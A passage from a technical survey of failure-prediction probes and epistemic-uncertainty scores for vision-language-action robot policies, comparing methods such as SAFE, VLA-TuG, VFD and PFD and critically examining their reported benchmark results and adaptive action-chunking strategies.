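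The tests again held out some tasks. VLABench is another simulated benchmark. The last two rows come from a real robot arm. The figures are balanced accuracies, averaged over three threshold settings.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP, familiar tasks | Hide-and-Seek, familiar tasks | SAFE-MLP, held-out tasks | Hide-and-Seek, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
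| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| π0.5, cubes (real) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, kitchen (real) | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

To isolate the effect of the labels, the team also trained a version of its own network that treated every step of a failed rollout as failing. Balanced accuracy dropped by 19 percentage points for both OpenVLA and π0. But that version did worse than SAFE-MLP, so the drop overstates how much SAFE's labels lower its accuracy.

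The loss across rollouts needs only one step that separates a failure from the successes, and that step can come long after the mistake. If a robot drops the carrot and keeps moving its empty gripper until time runs out, those late steps are easy to find because they look unlike any success. The second loss should make the score rise closer to the start of the failure, and the team reports that the score rose most steeply near the start that a vision-language model marked in the videos. But neither loss rewards a high score before the mistake.

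### Training only on steps before the failure

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained their probe, VLA-TuG, to raise its score before the mistake. This training requires a failure time for each failed rollout. Gemini, a vision-language model, labeled the recordings with the earliest moment when the mistake became apparent or, if there was no single mistake, the moment when a person would have taken over. If the robot was only too slow, the failure time was the end of the rollout.

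The published dataset has 3,180 simulated rollouts, of which 1,537 failed. 1,000 of the rollouts are from LIBERO-10, half with π0.5 and half with GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia. The other 2,180 are from GR00T on 218 tasks of LIBERO-X, a benchmark that adds increasingly large changes to the LIBERO tasks. The team separately recorded 399 rollouts of eight tasks on a real arm, 254 of which failed.

VLA-TuG takes features from a layer in the VLA's vision-language backbone. It averages them separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, and joins the averages into a vector of 6,144 numbers. A recurrent network processes these vectors and outputs the failure score. It also has an output that predicts the type of failure and another that is matched to a short description of what the robot is doing.

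Podolinsky and colleagues compared four ways to label a failed rollout. The table shows each one for a 20-second rollout that goes wrong at 8 seconds, using the team's 2.4-second window.

| Labeling | 0 to 5.6 s | 5.6 to 8 s | 8 to 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset (VLA-TuG) | failing | failing | left out |
| Onset | normal | failing | left out |
| Post-onset | normal | failing | failing |
| Whole rollout (SAFE) | failing | failing | failing |

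Pre-onset labeling excludes the steps after a mistake from the probe's training data, on the reasoning that they teach the probe to recognize a failed attempt, which does not help it predict one. It does not label these steps normal, because that would also be wrong.

The measure counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the marked failure time. It is the area under the curve of this early-detection rate against the false-alarm rate, up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 100. A detector that raises random alarms at the first step scores 20. The table shows results on held-out LIBERO-X tasks, including VLA-TuG with each of the four labelings. Both versions of SAFE use the same input features.

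| Held out from training | Pre-onset | Onset | Post-onset | Whole rollout | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | 40.2 | 39.9 | 31.3 | 38.4 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| Combinations of familiar elements | 47.0 | 36.6 | 25.0 | 31.3 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| A whole skill, such as stacking | 39.0 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 21.6 | 30.1 | 23.5 |

The advantage of pre-onset labeling is clearest when a whole skill is new. The abstract's gain of "up to 30%" is the relative difference between VLA-TuG's 39.0 and SAFE-LSTM's 30.1. VLA-TuG leads SAFE-MLP by less than one point on new combinations and is slightly behind both SAFE versions on single new tasks. When trained with whole-rollout labels, VLA-TuG did worse than SAFE-LSTM, which uses the same labels, so part of the benefit of pre-onset labels goes toward offsetting other differences between the two detectors.

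On held-out LIBERO-10 tasks, VLA-TuG scored higher than SAFE-LSTM with π0.5 (47.9 against 34.9) and lower with GR00T (47.4 against 51.2). On the real robot, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and SAFE-LSTM 25.1, not far above the 20 of random early alarms. Moving the marked failure times one second later put SAFE-LSTM ahead in this test.

Pre-onset labeling may also teach the probe which tasks and scenes tend to go wrong, which the team did not intend. It marks even the first step of a failed rollout as failing, before the robot has made a mistake. The features at that step depend on the task and the scene, so the probe can use them to lower its loss. In the LIBERO-10 rollouts, for example, the team blocked part of the main camera's view in half of the episodes to produce enough failures, and the blockage is visible from the first image. Under the measure used, an alarm based on the blockage counts as much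 as one that follows a bad grasp. An alarm one step before the failure also counts the same as one ten seconds before, so the scores are a poor guide to lead time.

### Bounding false alarms and late alarms together

To limit missed failures as well as false alarms, VLA-TuG uses Learn-then-Test, a calibration method that can limit several error rates at once. It needs successes and failures whose failure times are known:

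1. Choose a highest acceptable false-alarm rate α and a lowest acceptable early-detection rate β.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the calibration successes with an alarm and the calibration failures without an alarm in time.
3. For each of the two counts, compute the probability of a count that low if the true rate were exactly at the limit. Keep the larger of the two probabilities.
4. Accept the threshold only if this probability is very small.
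5. Among the accepted thresholds, use the one with the most early detections. If there are none, report that the targets cannot be certified.

Podolinsky and colleagues allow a 10% chance that an accepted threshold misses a target. They split this 10% over 40 starting points in a grid of 181 thresholds, giving each 0.25%. From each starting point, they test successive thresholds until one fails.

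Suppose the calibration set has 80 successes and 100 failures, and the targets are α = 20% and β = 35%. A threshold passes only if it flags at most 6 of the successes and catches at least 50 of the failures in time. A limit of exactly 20% would allow 16 false alarms among the 80 successes. The stricter requirements make the guarantee hold for at least 90% of calibration sets, not just on average over them.

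The team ran 14 tests on LIBERO-X with seven false-alarm targets. It could not certify the 10% target in any run. For each of the other false-alarm targets, it searched for the highest early-detection target that at least half of the runs could certify. The table gives the number of runs, calculated from the published percentages, that then met both targets on held-out tasks. The last column gives results for an ordinary conformal threshold on the same probe.

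| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified, of 14 | False-alarm target held | Early-detection target held | False-alarm target held, ordinary threshold, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of certified runs, as the introduction reports, and the early-detection target held in 57–90%. The 86% is 6 of the 7 certified runs, or 6 of the 14 attempted. Both targets can have held together in at most 6 of the 14 runs at any setting, although the abstract says that the bounds on false alarms and missed detections held in "up to 86% of runs". The abstract's figure of at most 21% for the alternatives is also slightly too low, since a conformal band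 met the 15% target in 4 of 14 runs, or 29%.

Even these counts come from few independent tests. Six of the 14 runs share two sets of held-out tasks, and only the eight runs with a new skill each have a separate set.

On familiar tasks, every certified run met both targets, while the ordinary threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57–71% of runs. That shortfall is less surprising given that the ordinary threshold's bound holds only on average and the test sets were so small.

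Learn-then-Test met its targets more often mainly because it set stricter thresholds. On held-out tasks, its 20% target gave an average false-alarm rate of 15.5% and an early-detection rate of 37.0%. An ordinary threshold with a 10% target had nearly the same averages, 15.6% and 35.3%, and gave a result in all 14 runs. Unlike the ordinary threshold, Learn-then-Test also provides a statement about missed failures, and it gives no result when the probe is too weak to support that statement.

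The certified rates are also modest. Flagging a random 15% of rollouts at the first step would meet the 15% and 15% targets. The 20% and 35% targets imply that at least 71% of alarms are correct, but only because about 58% of the LIBERO-X rollouts failed. If the policy failed in 10% of rollouts, the same targets would guarantee only that at least 16% of alarms are correct.

### Predicting the type of failure

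VLA-TuG also predicts one of ten failure types, such as a failed grasp or the wrong object, so that the response can fit the problem. On held-out LIBERO-X tasks, its top guess had a balanced accuracy of 20–26%, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common type. The right type was among its top three in 56–60% of cases, compared with 39–43%. On a new task for the real robot, its top guess was right in 22% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

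The team demonstrated using these predictions to steer the policy. After an alarm, the system pauses the policy, moves the gripper slightly according to the predicted failure type, and lets the policy continue. In one simulated rollout, a robot about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer put it in the right one after the system moved the gripper slightly left. The real arm missed a mushroom without the correction and grasped it after the system shifted the wrist camera towards it. The team states in the abstract that steering improves task success, but these are selected examples, and the team did not measure success rates with and without steering.

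### Measuring progress instead of failure

Another probe reads a VLA's features without needing any failures. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear function of π0.5's features to predict how much of the task remains. In a demonstration of T steps, the target at step t is 1 − t/T. At run time, the warning score is

(predicted share remaining) − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If demonstrations last 200 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 120. If the probe predicts 70%, the score is 0.3.

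The simulation test used six VLABench tasks with 100 rollouts each, half of them failures. The progress probe trained on 300 successful demonstrations, and SAFE also trained on 300 failed rollouts. For the last column, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained each detector on three tasks and tested it on the other three, over all 20 splits.

| Detector | Failures needed for training | AUROC, trained on all six tasks | AUROC, held-out tasks |
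|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| SAFE-LSTM | yes | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Progress probe | no | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ACE | no | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| logpZO | no | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| FIPER's novelty score | no | 0.87 | 0.66 |

The scores that measure unfamiliarity lost most of their value on new tasks, but the progress probe and ACE did not.

The progress score partly measures elapsed time, though. After 200 steps in the example, the expected share remaining turns negative, so the score keeps rising even if the probe predicts that nothing remains, reaching 0.5 at step 300. The AUROC uses each rollout's highest score, so some of the 0.91 may reflect rollout length. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe detected 64% of the failures, on average 60% of the way through the episode. SAFE-LSTM detected 72%, on average 53% of the way through.

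Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the scores of individual time steps in 120 rollouts of six tasks on a real arm. On held-out tasks, the progress probe had an average AUROC of 0.81, against 0.69 for logpZO and 0.60 for SAFE-MLP. With all six tasks in the training set, the reported averages are 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for logpZO, but the six task results in the same table average 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for logpZO. The probe's result for pouring coffee beans is also odd: 0.26 with that task in training and 0.84 without it.

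### Alarms with named features

A failure probe outputs a number but no reason for it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIND, a monitor whose inputs are labeled with concepts. A sparse autoencoder expresses each of the policy's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. MIND then matches these features to concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". It accepts a match only if the concept is true in at least 90% of the cases in which the feature is active in new episodes.

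At each step, the monitor records whether each named feature is active, how often it was active recently and how often it has switched on and off. A logistic model turns these numbers into a failure score. It learns from successful rollouts and the part of each failed rollout after the failure began. Because the model is linear, the score splits exactly into contributions from each feature. If "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not, the monitor can report that the policy closed the gripper too early.

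With π0.5 in simulation, MIND had an AUROC of 0.991 and wrongly flagged 3% of successful attempts. The same type of alarm applied to all of the policy's internal features had an AUROC of 0.988 and wrongly flagged 6%. On a real arm, with a few dozen attempts in total, the main monitors were not reliably better than chance, partly because the operator ended failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong.

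MIND usually detects failures after they begin rather than predicting them. With π0.5, its alarm came a median of 10 steps after the failure began. With OpenVLA, 7% to 21% of the alarms from one version of MIND came before the failure began. A timer that raises the alarm when a rollout outlasts 95% of successes took 49 to 158 steps, so MIND measured more than duration. Its explanations were less accurate than its alarms. The notes that a language model wrote from the record gave the right failure type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

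### What recorded failures add

Failure probes mostly do better than unfamiliarity scores on new tasks, but the advantage varies widely. SAFE-MLP's AUROC on new tasks was seven percentage points higher than logpZO's in SAFE's own paper, 26 points higher in the progress-probe study's simulated test, and nine points lower on that study's real robot. In the Hide-and-Seek comparison, the unfamiliarity scores were also given features from failed rollouts, so the results don't show how well a detector works without failure data. The progress probe's results suggest that a detector can carry over to new tasks without failure data if it measures how the attempt is going.

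Rollouts are easy to label, but failures become harder to collect as policies improve. Outcome labels require only a check at the end of each rollout, and the automatic failure times for VLA-TuG cost about one cent per failed episode. A policy that succeeds in 98% of rollouts, however, needs about 5,000 of them to produce 100 failures. Both policies that Podolinsky and colleagues tested rarely failed on the standard LIBERO tasks, so the team blocked the camera view to cause failures. Failures produced this way may differ from those in ordinary use.

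A failure probe also works only with the policy whose features it learned. Another VLA has different features, and further training can change those of the same VLA. Retraining VLA-TuG takes 6.8 seconds on one graphics card, so most of the work is collecting new rollouts. Engineers could run old camera images through the new policy to get its features, but the outcome labels would still describe what the old policy did. The value function for opening doors had the same problem. A progress probe avoids this problem because the demonstrations and their progress labels stay the same, and only the features need recomputing. But Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their probe only on π0.5, so it is unclear how well other VLAs' features track progress.

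## 2026: measuring lack of training data in large robot policies

In 2026, several research groups tried to do without recorded failures by measuring epistemic uncertainty, since a policy with few relevant demonstrations should fail more often. The classical method, an ensemble, takes a lot of compute for large policies because it requires training several copies. SmolVLA is small for a VLA, with 550 million parameters, yet Keller and colleagues needed about four GPU-hours to train a second copy, which then needed more training after every update of the first. FastWAM, a policy that also learns to predict video, has six billion parameters.

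### Comparing two policies at each generation step

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues reduced the ensemble to two networks. They fine-tuned one pretrained policy twice on the same demonstrations, shuffled differently each time.

Comparing finished chunks from the two networks would confuse uncertainty with several correct plans. Suppose both networks pass an obstacle on the left (−1) and on the right (+1) equally often. They have learned the same behavior, but a chunk from one and a chunk from the other lie on opposite sides half of the time, so their average distance is 1. Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) therefore compares the networks during generation:

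1. The first network starts from random noise and takes its usual ten flow steps towards an action chunk.
2. At each step, the second network also computes a velocity for the same half-finished chunk.
3. The squared difference between the two velocities, multiplied by a weight, is added to the score.

With A_s for the half-finished chunk at position s, the score is

VFD(o) = mean over starting noise of (1/10) Σ_s (s / (1 − s)) · ‖v₁(o, A_s, s) − v₂(o, A_s, s)‖²

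The full version also swaps the roles of the two networks and averages the results. The weight is 0 at pure noise, 1 halfway through and 9 at the last step (s = 0.9), which accounts for 47% of the total weight. This weighting comes from a theorem in the paper, which shows that the weighted sum equals the KL divergence between the two networks' action distributions if the velocities are exact and the steps are infinitely small. The score is therefore zero if both networks go left half the time and right half the time. It is high if one network always goes left and the other always goes right.

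The average KL divergence between pairs of networks is only an upper bound on the epistemic term in the entropy formula. With two networks, that term cannot exceed 1 bit, but VFD has no upper limit. The score can rank situations, but its value does not measure how much knowledge is missing.

To make VFD fast enough for a moving robot, the team uses only the acting policy's path and compares velocities at a few of the ten steps. Without the monitor, SmolVLA takes 170 milliseconds to produce a chunk. The table shows how much time the monitor adds and how accurate it is on 152 real rollouts.

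| Compared with the acting policy | Flow steps compared | Chunks per call | Added time (ms) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three more fine-tuned networks | 4 | 8 | 251 | 0.78 |
| One more fine-tuned network | 4 | 8 | 89 | 0.73 |
| One more fine-tuned network | 1 | 8 | 49 | 0.72 |
| One more fine-tuned network | 1 | 1 | 32 | 0.70 |
| A copy with random noise added to its weights | 1 | 1 | 29 | 0.68 |

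The versions with a second trained network add at least 19% to the computing time. The noisy copy in the last row needs no training. The team tried up to 64 combinations of noise strengths for it, apparently on the same rollouts, so 0.68 is probably too high.

They also tried a Laplace approximation, which estimates how far the last-layer weights of a trained network could vary and still fit the data. It took about five hours per checkpoint, compared with 30 minutes to fine-tune a second network, and its scores followed success rates less closely.

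### Random changes to one network's weights

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, rely entirely on altered copies of one policy. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), changes selected weight matrices W in the vision-language part of the network:

W′ = W + (σ / √d) · P Qᵀ

P and Q are random matrices with 64 columns each, d is the number of inputs of W, and σ sets the strength of the change. The product P Qᵀ is as large as W, but the computer only stores the two thin matrices. Four altered copies and the original each compute a chunk from the same starting noise, so the chunks differ only because the weights do. The score is the variance of the five chunks, averaged over their steps and action components and then over the last five policy calls.

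If the demonstrations firmly determine the action, small changes to the weights should hardly affect it. However, a randomly altered copy may fit the demonstrations worse than the original, whereas every member of an ensemble is trained to fit them. PFD therefore measures how sensitive the policy is to its weights, which is only a substitute for disagreement among networks that fit the data equally well. A fork can also cause false alarms, because a tiny change in the weights can switch the plan if the fixed starting noise lies close to the border between left and right.

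The strength σ also needs tuning. The best value was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation, 0.1 for π0.5 on a real arm, and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA with continuous actions). On the real arm, a strength of 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.40, worse than chance. Lee and Har chose the σ whose score best separated failures from successes, using ten failed rollouts on the real arm. PFD needs no training, but tuning it this way requires some failures.

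### Measuring how well the demonstrations cover a situation

Keller and colleagues dispense with the second set of weights. They run the trained policy once over its demonstrations, store its internal features, and score a new observation by how poorly the stored ones cover it:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z), with k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here z is the feature vector of the new observation, Z holds the stored vectors, K holds the similarities between them, ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and λ is a small constant. With a single stored observation, the formula reduces to 1 − k² / (1 + λ), where k is its similarity to the new one. For λ = 0.001, a new observation identical to the stored one scores 0.001, one with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.75, and a very different one scores almost 1.

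This quantity is the variance of a Gaussian process, the model that Menda and colleagues used to check their ensembles. VLA-FAIL's feature distance also uses stored statistics, but it measures how far an observation is from the average of all demonstrations. If the demonstrations form two groups, a point midway between them has a small feature distance but a high kernel variance.

The formula does not use the demonstrated actions, so a situation with many contradictory demonstrations counts as well covered even if the policy learned nothing useful from them. The score also misses any difference that the policy's features discard, as does an ensemble with a shared backbone.

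Keller and colleagues attached two such uncertainty heads to SmolVLA. KV-CTX reads the features of the vision-language backbone, and KV-DEC reads the last hidden layer of the action generator at the ninth of ten flow steps. Fitting a head to about 1,500 stored observations took well under a second once the features were available. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 GPU-minutes with KV-CTX, 8.9 with KV-DEC and 38.8 with VFD. This comparison uses the full version of VFD, and the shortened one for moving robots would narrow the gap.

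### Paths, tokens and jerky movements

ACCEL scores a flow policy's path from noise to an action, and the shape of that path can reflect both missing data and harmless variety among good actions. In the obstacle example, with a starting noise of 0.5, the ideal path is straight, with a constant velocity of 0.5, if +1 is the only correct action. If −1 and +1 are equally good, the path first heads towards their average, 0, and turns towards +1 only about 40% of the way through. A score that rises whenever the path bends would flag this harmless choice, but VFD would not, because two networks that have both learned the choice produce paths that bend in the same way.

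The ReAP tests do not show how many of ACCEL's false alarms came from situations with several correct actions.

Policies such as OpenVLA and π0-FAST output actions as discrete tokens, so they assign a probability to every option. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VoxelSBFL*, list four uncertainty scores for such policies from an earlier study by Valle and coauthors. In their usual definitions, these are:

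- token probability, the probability of the chosen token
- prediction confidence score, the gap between the two most probable tokens
- DeepGini, 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities
- entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p.

If the policy gives the tokens for left and right a probability of 0.5 each at an obstacle, the four scores are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 bit. The scores would be the same if the policy had not learned which side was correct, because they measure only the spread of one network's predictions.

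The earlier study, by Kanwal and colleagues, also tested eight metrics that need no access to the network, using 96,000 simulated attempts by four VLAs to pick up an object. Three measure how unsteady the commanded actions are, and five measure the quality of the gripper's movement, for example how jerky it is. The best of the instability metrics had an AUROC of 0.655. The team's own method reached 0.704. It divides the workspace into small cubes and records how strongly passing through each one was associated with failure in earlier attempts. The method needs recorded failures, and it scores complete rollouts, so it can use movements made after the attempt had already gone wrong.

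Kanwal and colleagues left out the four token scores because they add computation and not every policy provides the probabilities. Their results therefore don't show how token scores compare with the motion metrics.

### What the LIBERO evaluation rewards

To check that VFD tracks epistemic uncertainty, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues tested whether tasks with high scores also have low success rates. They scored the starting images of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, averaged the scores for each task and computed the rank correlation between these averages and the success rates. They repeated this as they added randomly chosen demonstrations. Keller and colleagues ran the same test with SmolVLA before adding demonstrations and after adding five in each of ten rounds.

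In the table, 1 means the rankings by uncertainty and by failure rate are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. X-VLA and FastWAM appear only in the original test. The action distance is the average distance between finished chunks from the two networks. GU measures the spread of the chunks that the networks generate from the same noise. DECU compares the networks' velocities at a single point, 99.5% of the way through generation.

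| Score | Networks | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM | SmolVLA, repeated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 2 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| GU | 2 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Action distance | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 0.56 |
| DECU | 2 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| ACE | 1 | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Token entropy | 1 | 0.10 | – | – | −0.09 |
| Perplexity | 1 | −0.04 | – | – | −0.14 |
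| KV-CTX | 1 | – | – | – | 0.77 |
| KV-DEC | 1 | – | – | – | 0.75 |
| Number of demonstrations | 0 | – | – | – | 0.82 |

VFD did best on all three policies in the original test, and the two uncertainty heads matched it in the repeated test. Token entropy and perplexity did badly, but this is weak evidence of how they would do on policies that output action tokens. SmolVLA outputs continuous actions, so both scores measure how well its language model predicts its own input. Perplexity, for instance, measures how predictable the wording of the instruction is.

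For the last row, Keller and colleagues ranked the tasks by how many demonstrations of each were in the policy's training data, instead of using an uncertainty score. This did at least as well as every learned score because, at the start of their test, the training data included only three of the ten tasks. The policy succeeded in 70–88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed at the other seven, so any score that separated the two groups would do well.

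Among the nine scores, those that followed the number of demonstrations more closely also followed success more closely. The correlation between these two degrees of closeness was above 0.99 at the start and 0.94 after ten rounds. Even ACE followed the number of demonstrations at first, with a rank correlation of 0.64, because the policy's actions varied more on tasks it had never seen. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, ACE's correlation had fallen to 0.21, while VFD's was still 0.82.

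The LIBERO evaluation therefore mainly tests how well a score can distinguish tasks covered in training from tasks that were not. This is useful when a robot is given a new task, since nobody has a count of relevant demonstrations for an arbitrary request. The evaluation hardly tests whether a score can predict which attempts at a familiar task will fail, which a supervisor needs to know when a robot repeats one task.

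After ten rounds, Keller and colleagues separately tested how well the scores predicted failure from the first observation, by comparing attempts at the same task from different starting positions. The AUROC was 0.61 for KV-DEC, 0.57 for KV-CTX, 0.55 for VFD and 0.54 for GU. ACE and the two language scores were near or below chance.

Part of the reason is chance. Repeated attempts from the same starting position often ended differently, and this accounted for 44% of the variation in outcomes. Reproducible differences between starting positions accounted for 20–25%, and differences between tasks accounted for the rest. No score computed before the robot moves can predict how repeated attempts from the same position will differ, but a score computed during the rollout might detect a slip once it happens.

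### Detecting failures during the rollout

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues tested VFD as a live alarm on the T-block task, on LIBERO-Plus with SmolVLA, and on a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. They set one threshold per task at the 90th percentile of the highest scores from 10 or 20 successful rollouts. VFD's balanced accuracy averaged 0.72, compared with 0.64 for logpZO, the best baseline. It reached 0.79 on LIBERO-Plus but only 0.64 on the T-block task, where nothing in the scene had changed and the policy failed in 80% of rollouts.

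VFD's advantage comes from fewer false alarms. It flagged 19% of the successes and logpZO flagged 42%, which implies that VFD caught about 63% of the failures and logpZO about 70%. VFD's false alarm rate is well above the 10% target used to set the thresholds. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, VFD would raise about 63 correct alarms and 171 false ones in 1,000 rollouts. Its timestep-wise accuracy was only 0.60.

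Lee and Har tested PFD with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects, changes the surroundings or alters the objects' appearance. They recorded 500 rollouts for each of 12 task sets. They also tested a real arm whose policy had learned to put a green cup in a box, but gave it a black cup. This test included 30 successes and 20 failures. All detectors used thresholds from unchanged scenes. "Action variance" is the variance of five action chunks from the unaltered policy, each started from different noise.

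| Score | AUROC, LIBERO-PRO | Balanced accuracy, LIBERO-PRO | AUROC, black cup | Balanced accuracy, black cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| RND | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| ACE | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Action variance | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| PFD | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

PFD had a higher AUROC than action variance in all 12 sets, so varying the weights provided information that varying the noise did not. Its lead over ACE is less certain. ACE had the higher AUROC in six of the 12 sets, and most of PFD's average lead comes from one set with moved objects, where ACE was worse than chance. Without that set, the averages differ by only 0.006. The sets also contain different numbers of failures. In one, the policy succeeded in 97.8% of rollouts, so the AUROC for that set depends on 11 failures.

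With the black cup, simple novelty detection by RND did best. Lee and Har suggest that in a single, tightly controlled task, an unusual observation more often means that something has gone wrong. PFD would also take little compute with only one or two altered networks, though the paper gives no computing times. Comparing the original network with a single altered copy gave an average AUROC of 0.85 on LIBERO-PRO, against 0.87 with four copies.

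Neither study compares its detector with a simple timer, so rollout length may explain part of both results.

### Missing data that does no harm

Keller and colleagues tested the link between missing data and failure directly by training new policies on all ten LIBERO-10 tasks and then changing one input at a time. They measured how well each score separated changed starting observations from unchanged ones of the same task, and how much each change lowered the success rate.

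Changes that the scores detected better also tended to reduce the policy's success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79 for KV-DEC, KV-CTX and VFD. When the wrist camera's image was black, all three scores detected the change perfectly and the policy never succeeded. But mild noise on the camera images raised the score of a head that uses only the wrist camera, with no observed loss of success. Some changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly reduced success by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points.

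A score can also miss a change completely. When the robot's reported gripper position was wrong by 3 centimetres, KV-CTX performed at chance (AUROC 0.50), and KV-DEC and VFD reached only 0.62. A separate head given only the robot's joint and position readings detected the error every time. Such single-input heads can identify the faulty input, but they miss unfamiliar combinations. When the instruction came from another task and named objects absent from the scene, every single-input head performed at chance, because the instruction and the scene were each familiar. KV-DEC detected the mismatch with an AUROC of 1.00 and VFD with 0.97.

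Within-task prediction improved when the test included such changes. From the first observation, the AUROC for failure was 0.79 for KV-DEC, 0.76 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for VFD, compared with 0.55 to 0.61 on the standard starting positions. Keller and colleagues chose the changes themselves, and several, such as the black wrist image and strongly reworded instructions, were both easy to detect and very harmful. How well the scores predict failure in ordinary use depends on how many of the robot's failures have causes like these.

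## Policies that act on their own uncertainty

The scores described so far trigger an alarm, after which a person or a backup controller has to act. Uncertainty can also change the robot's next movements, as in the steering that follows a VLA-TuG alarm. Most methods that do this leave the trained network unchanged and adjust how the robot uses the network's output, usually by changing how many actions of a chunk it executes before the next policy call.

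### Averaging plans or choosing one

ACT, a 2023 policy from Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, can predict a new chunk of actions at every step and average the overlapping predictions for the current step. The averaging smooths the movement but ignores uncertainty, so it can blend an older plan to pass an obstacle on the left with a newer plan to pass it on the right.

*Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang et al., 2026) describes two alternatives that keep one plan. Bidirectional Decoding samples several chunks and picks one, using one score for how well the chunk continues the previous plan and another to keep the policy reactive. SGAC compares the first action of the previous chunk with the newly generated one and updates the chunk selectively. In effect, it uses a consistency check like STAC's to decide whether to change plans. Both methods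 still use a fixed execution horizon.

A flow policy can also adjust how many generation steps it takes. Where only one action is correct, the path from noise to action is straight, so one full step is enough. Where two actions are equally good, the path bends, as in the ACCEL example, and a single step would land between them. A policy that can estimate the spread of correct actions could therefore take one step where the spread is small and more steps where it is large.

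### How long to follow a plan

The choice of execution horizon can decide whether a policy works at all. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a version of π0.5 that predicts 50 actions per chunk. On one LIBERO suite, it succeeded in 94.9% of rollouts when the robot executed 10 actions from each chunk and in 71.5% when it executed all 50. But a longer horizon sometimes works better. In *PACE* (Nie, Li et al., 2026), a two-armed robot that puts bottles in a dustbin succeeded 0.3% of the time with a horizon of 5 and 79.3% with a horizon of 25.

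Long horizons make the robot slow to react, and short ones let it switch between plans. Wang and colleagues also saw a real robot stall when it executed five or fewer actions per call, because the first few actions of each chunk were tiny movements. Frequent calls take more computing time. With GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO, Nie and colleagues measured 78 policy calls and 10.1 seconds of computation per successful episode at a horizon of 2, compared with 10 calls and 1.2 seconds at a horizon of 16.

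Wang and colleagues express the trade-off as a loss for a rollout of L steps with horizon e:

loss(e) = (L/e − 1) · δ + L · k · log e

Here δ is the loss added by each switch between chunks, and k sets how quickly the robot drifts from what an expert would do. The loss is lowest at a horizon of e = δ/k. With L = 200, δ = 10 and k = 1, the loss is 712 for a horizon of 5, 651 for 10 and 812 for 50.

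This model assumes a particular form of drift and implies a single best horizon. Nie and colleagues found a more irregular pattern when they tried horizons up to 50. In a bell-ringing task, success peaked at a horizon of about 6, was nearly 40 percentage points lower around 25 and peaked again near 35. The best horizon was 8 for stacking two bowls and 37 for emptying a bin. The need for new observations also changes during a rollout, since a robot needs less feedback to carry a cup across a table than to grasp it.

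### Stopping before the uncertainty jumps

Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC), the method of Liang and colleagues, chooses a new horizon at each policy call:

1. The policy samples 20 chunks from the same observation.
2. For each future step, AAC computes the entropy of the sampled translations, rotations and gripper commands and adds the three values.
3. It averages these sums over the first action, the first two, the first three, and so on.
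4. It finds the largest increase from one average to the next and stops just before it.
5. If the robot would hardly move by then, it lengthens the horizon until the planned movement exceeds a minimum.

Suppose the averages are 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.65. The increases are 0.02, 0.03, 0.35 and 0.05, so the robot executes three actions. If those three actions don't reach the minimum movement but five do, it executes five.

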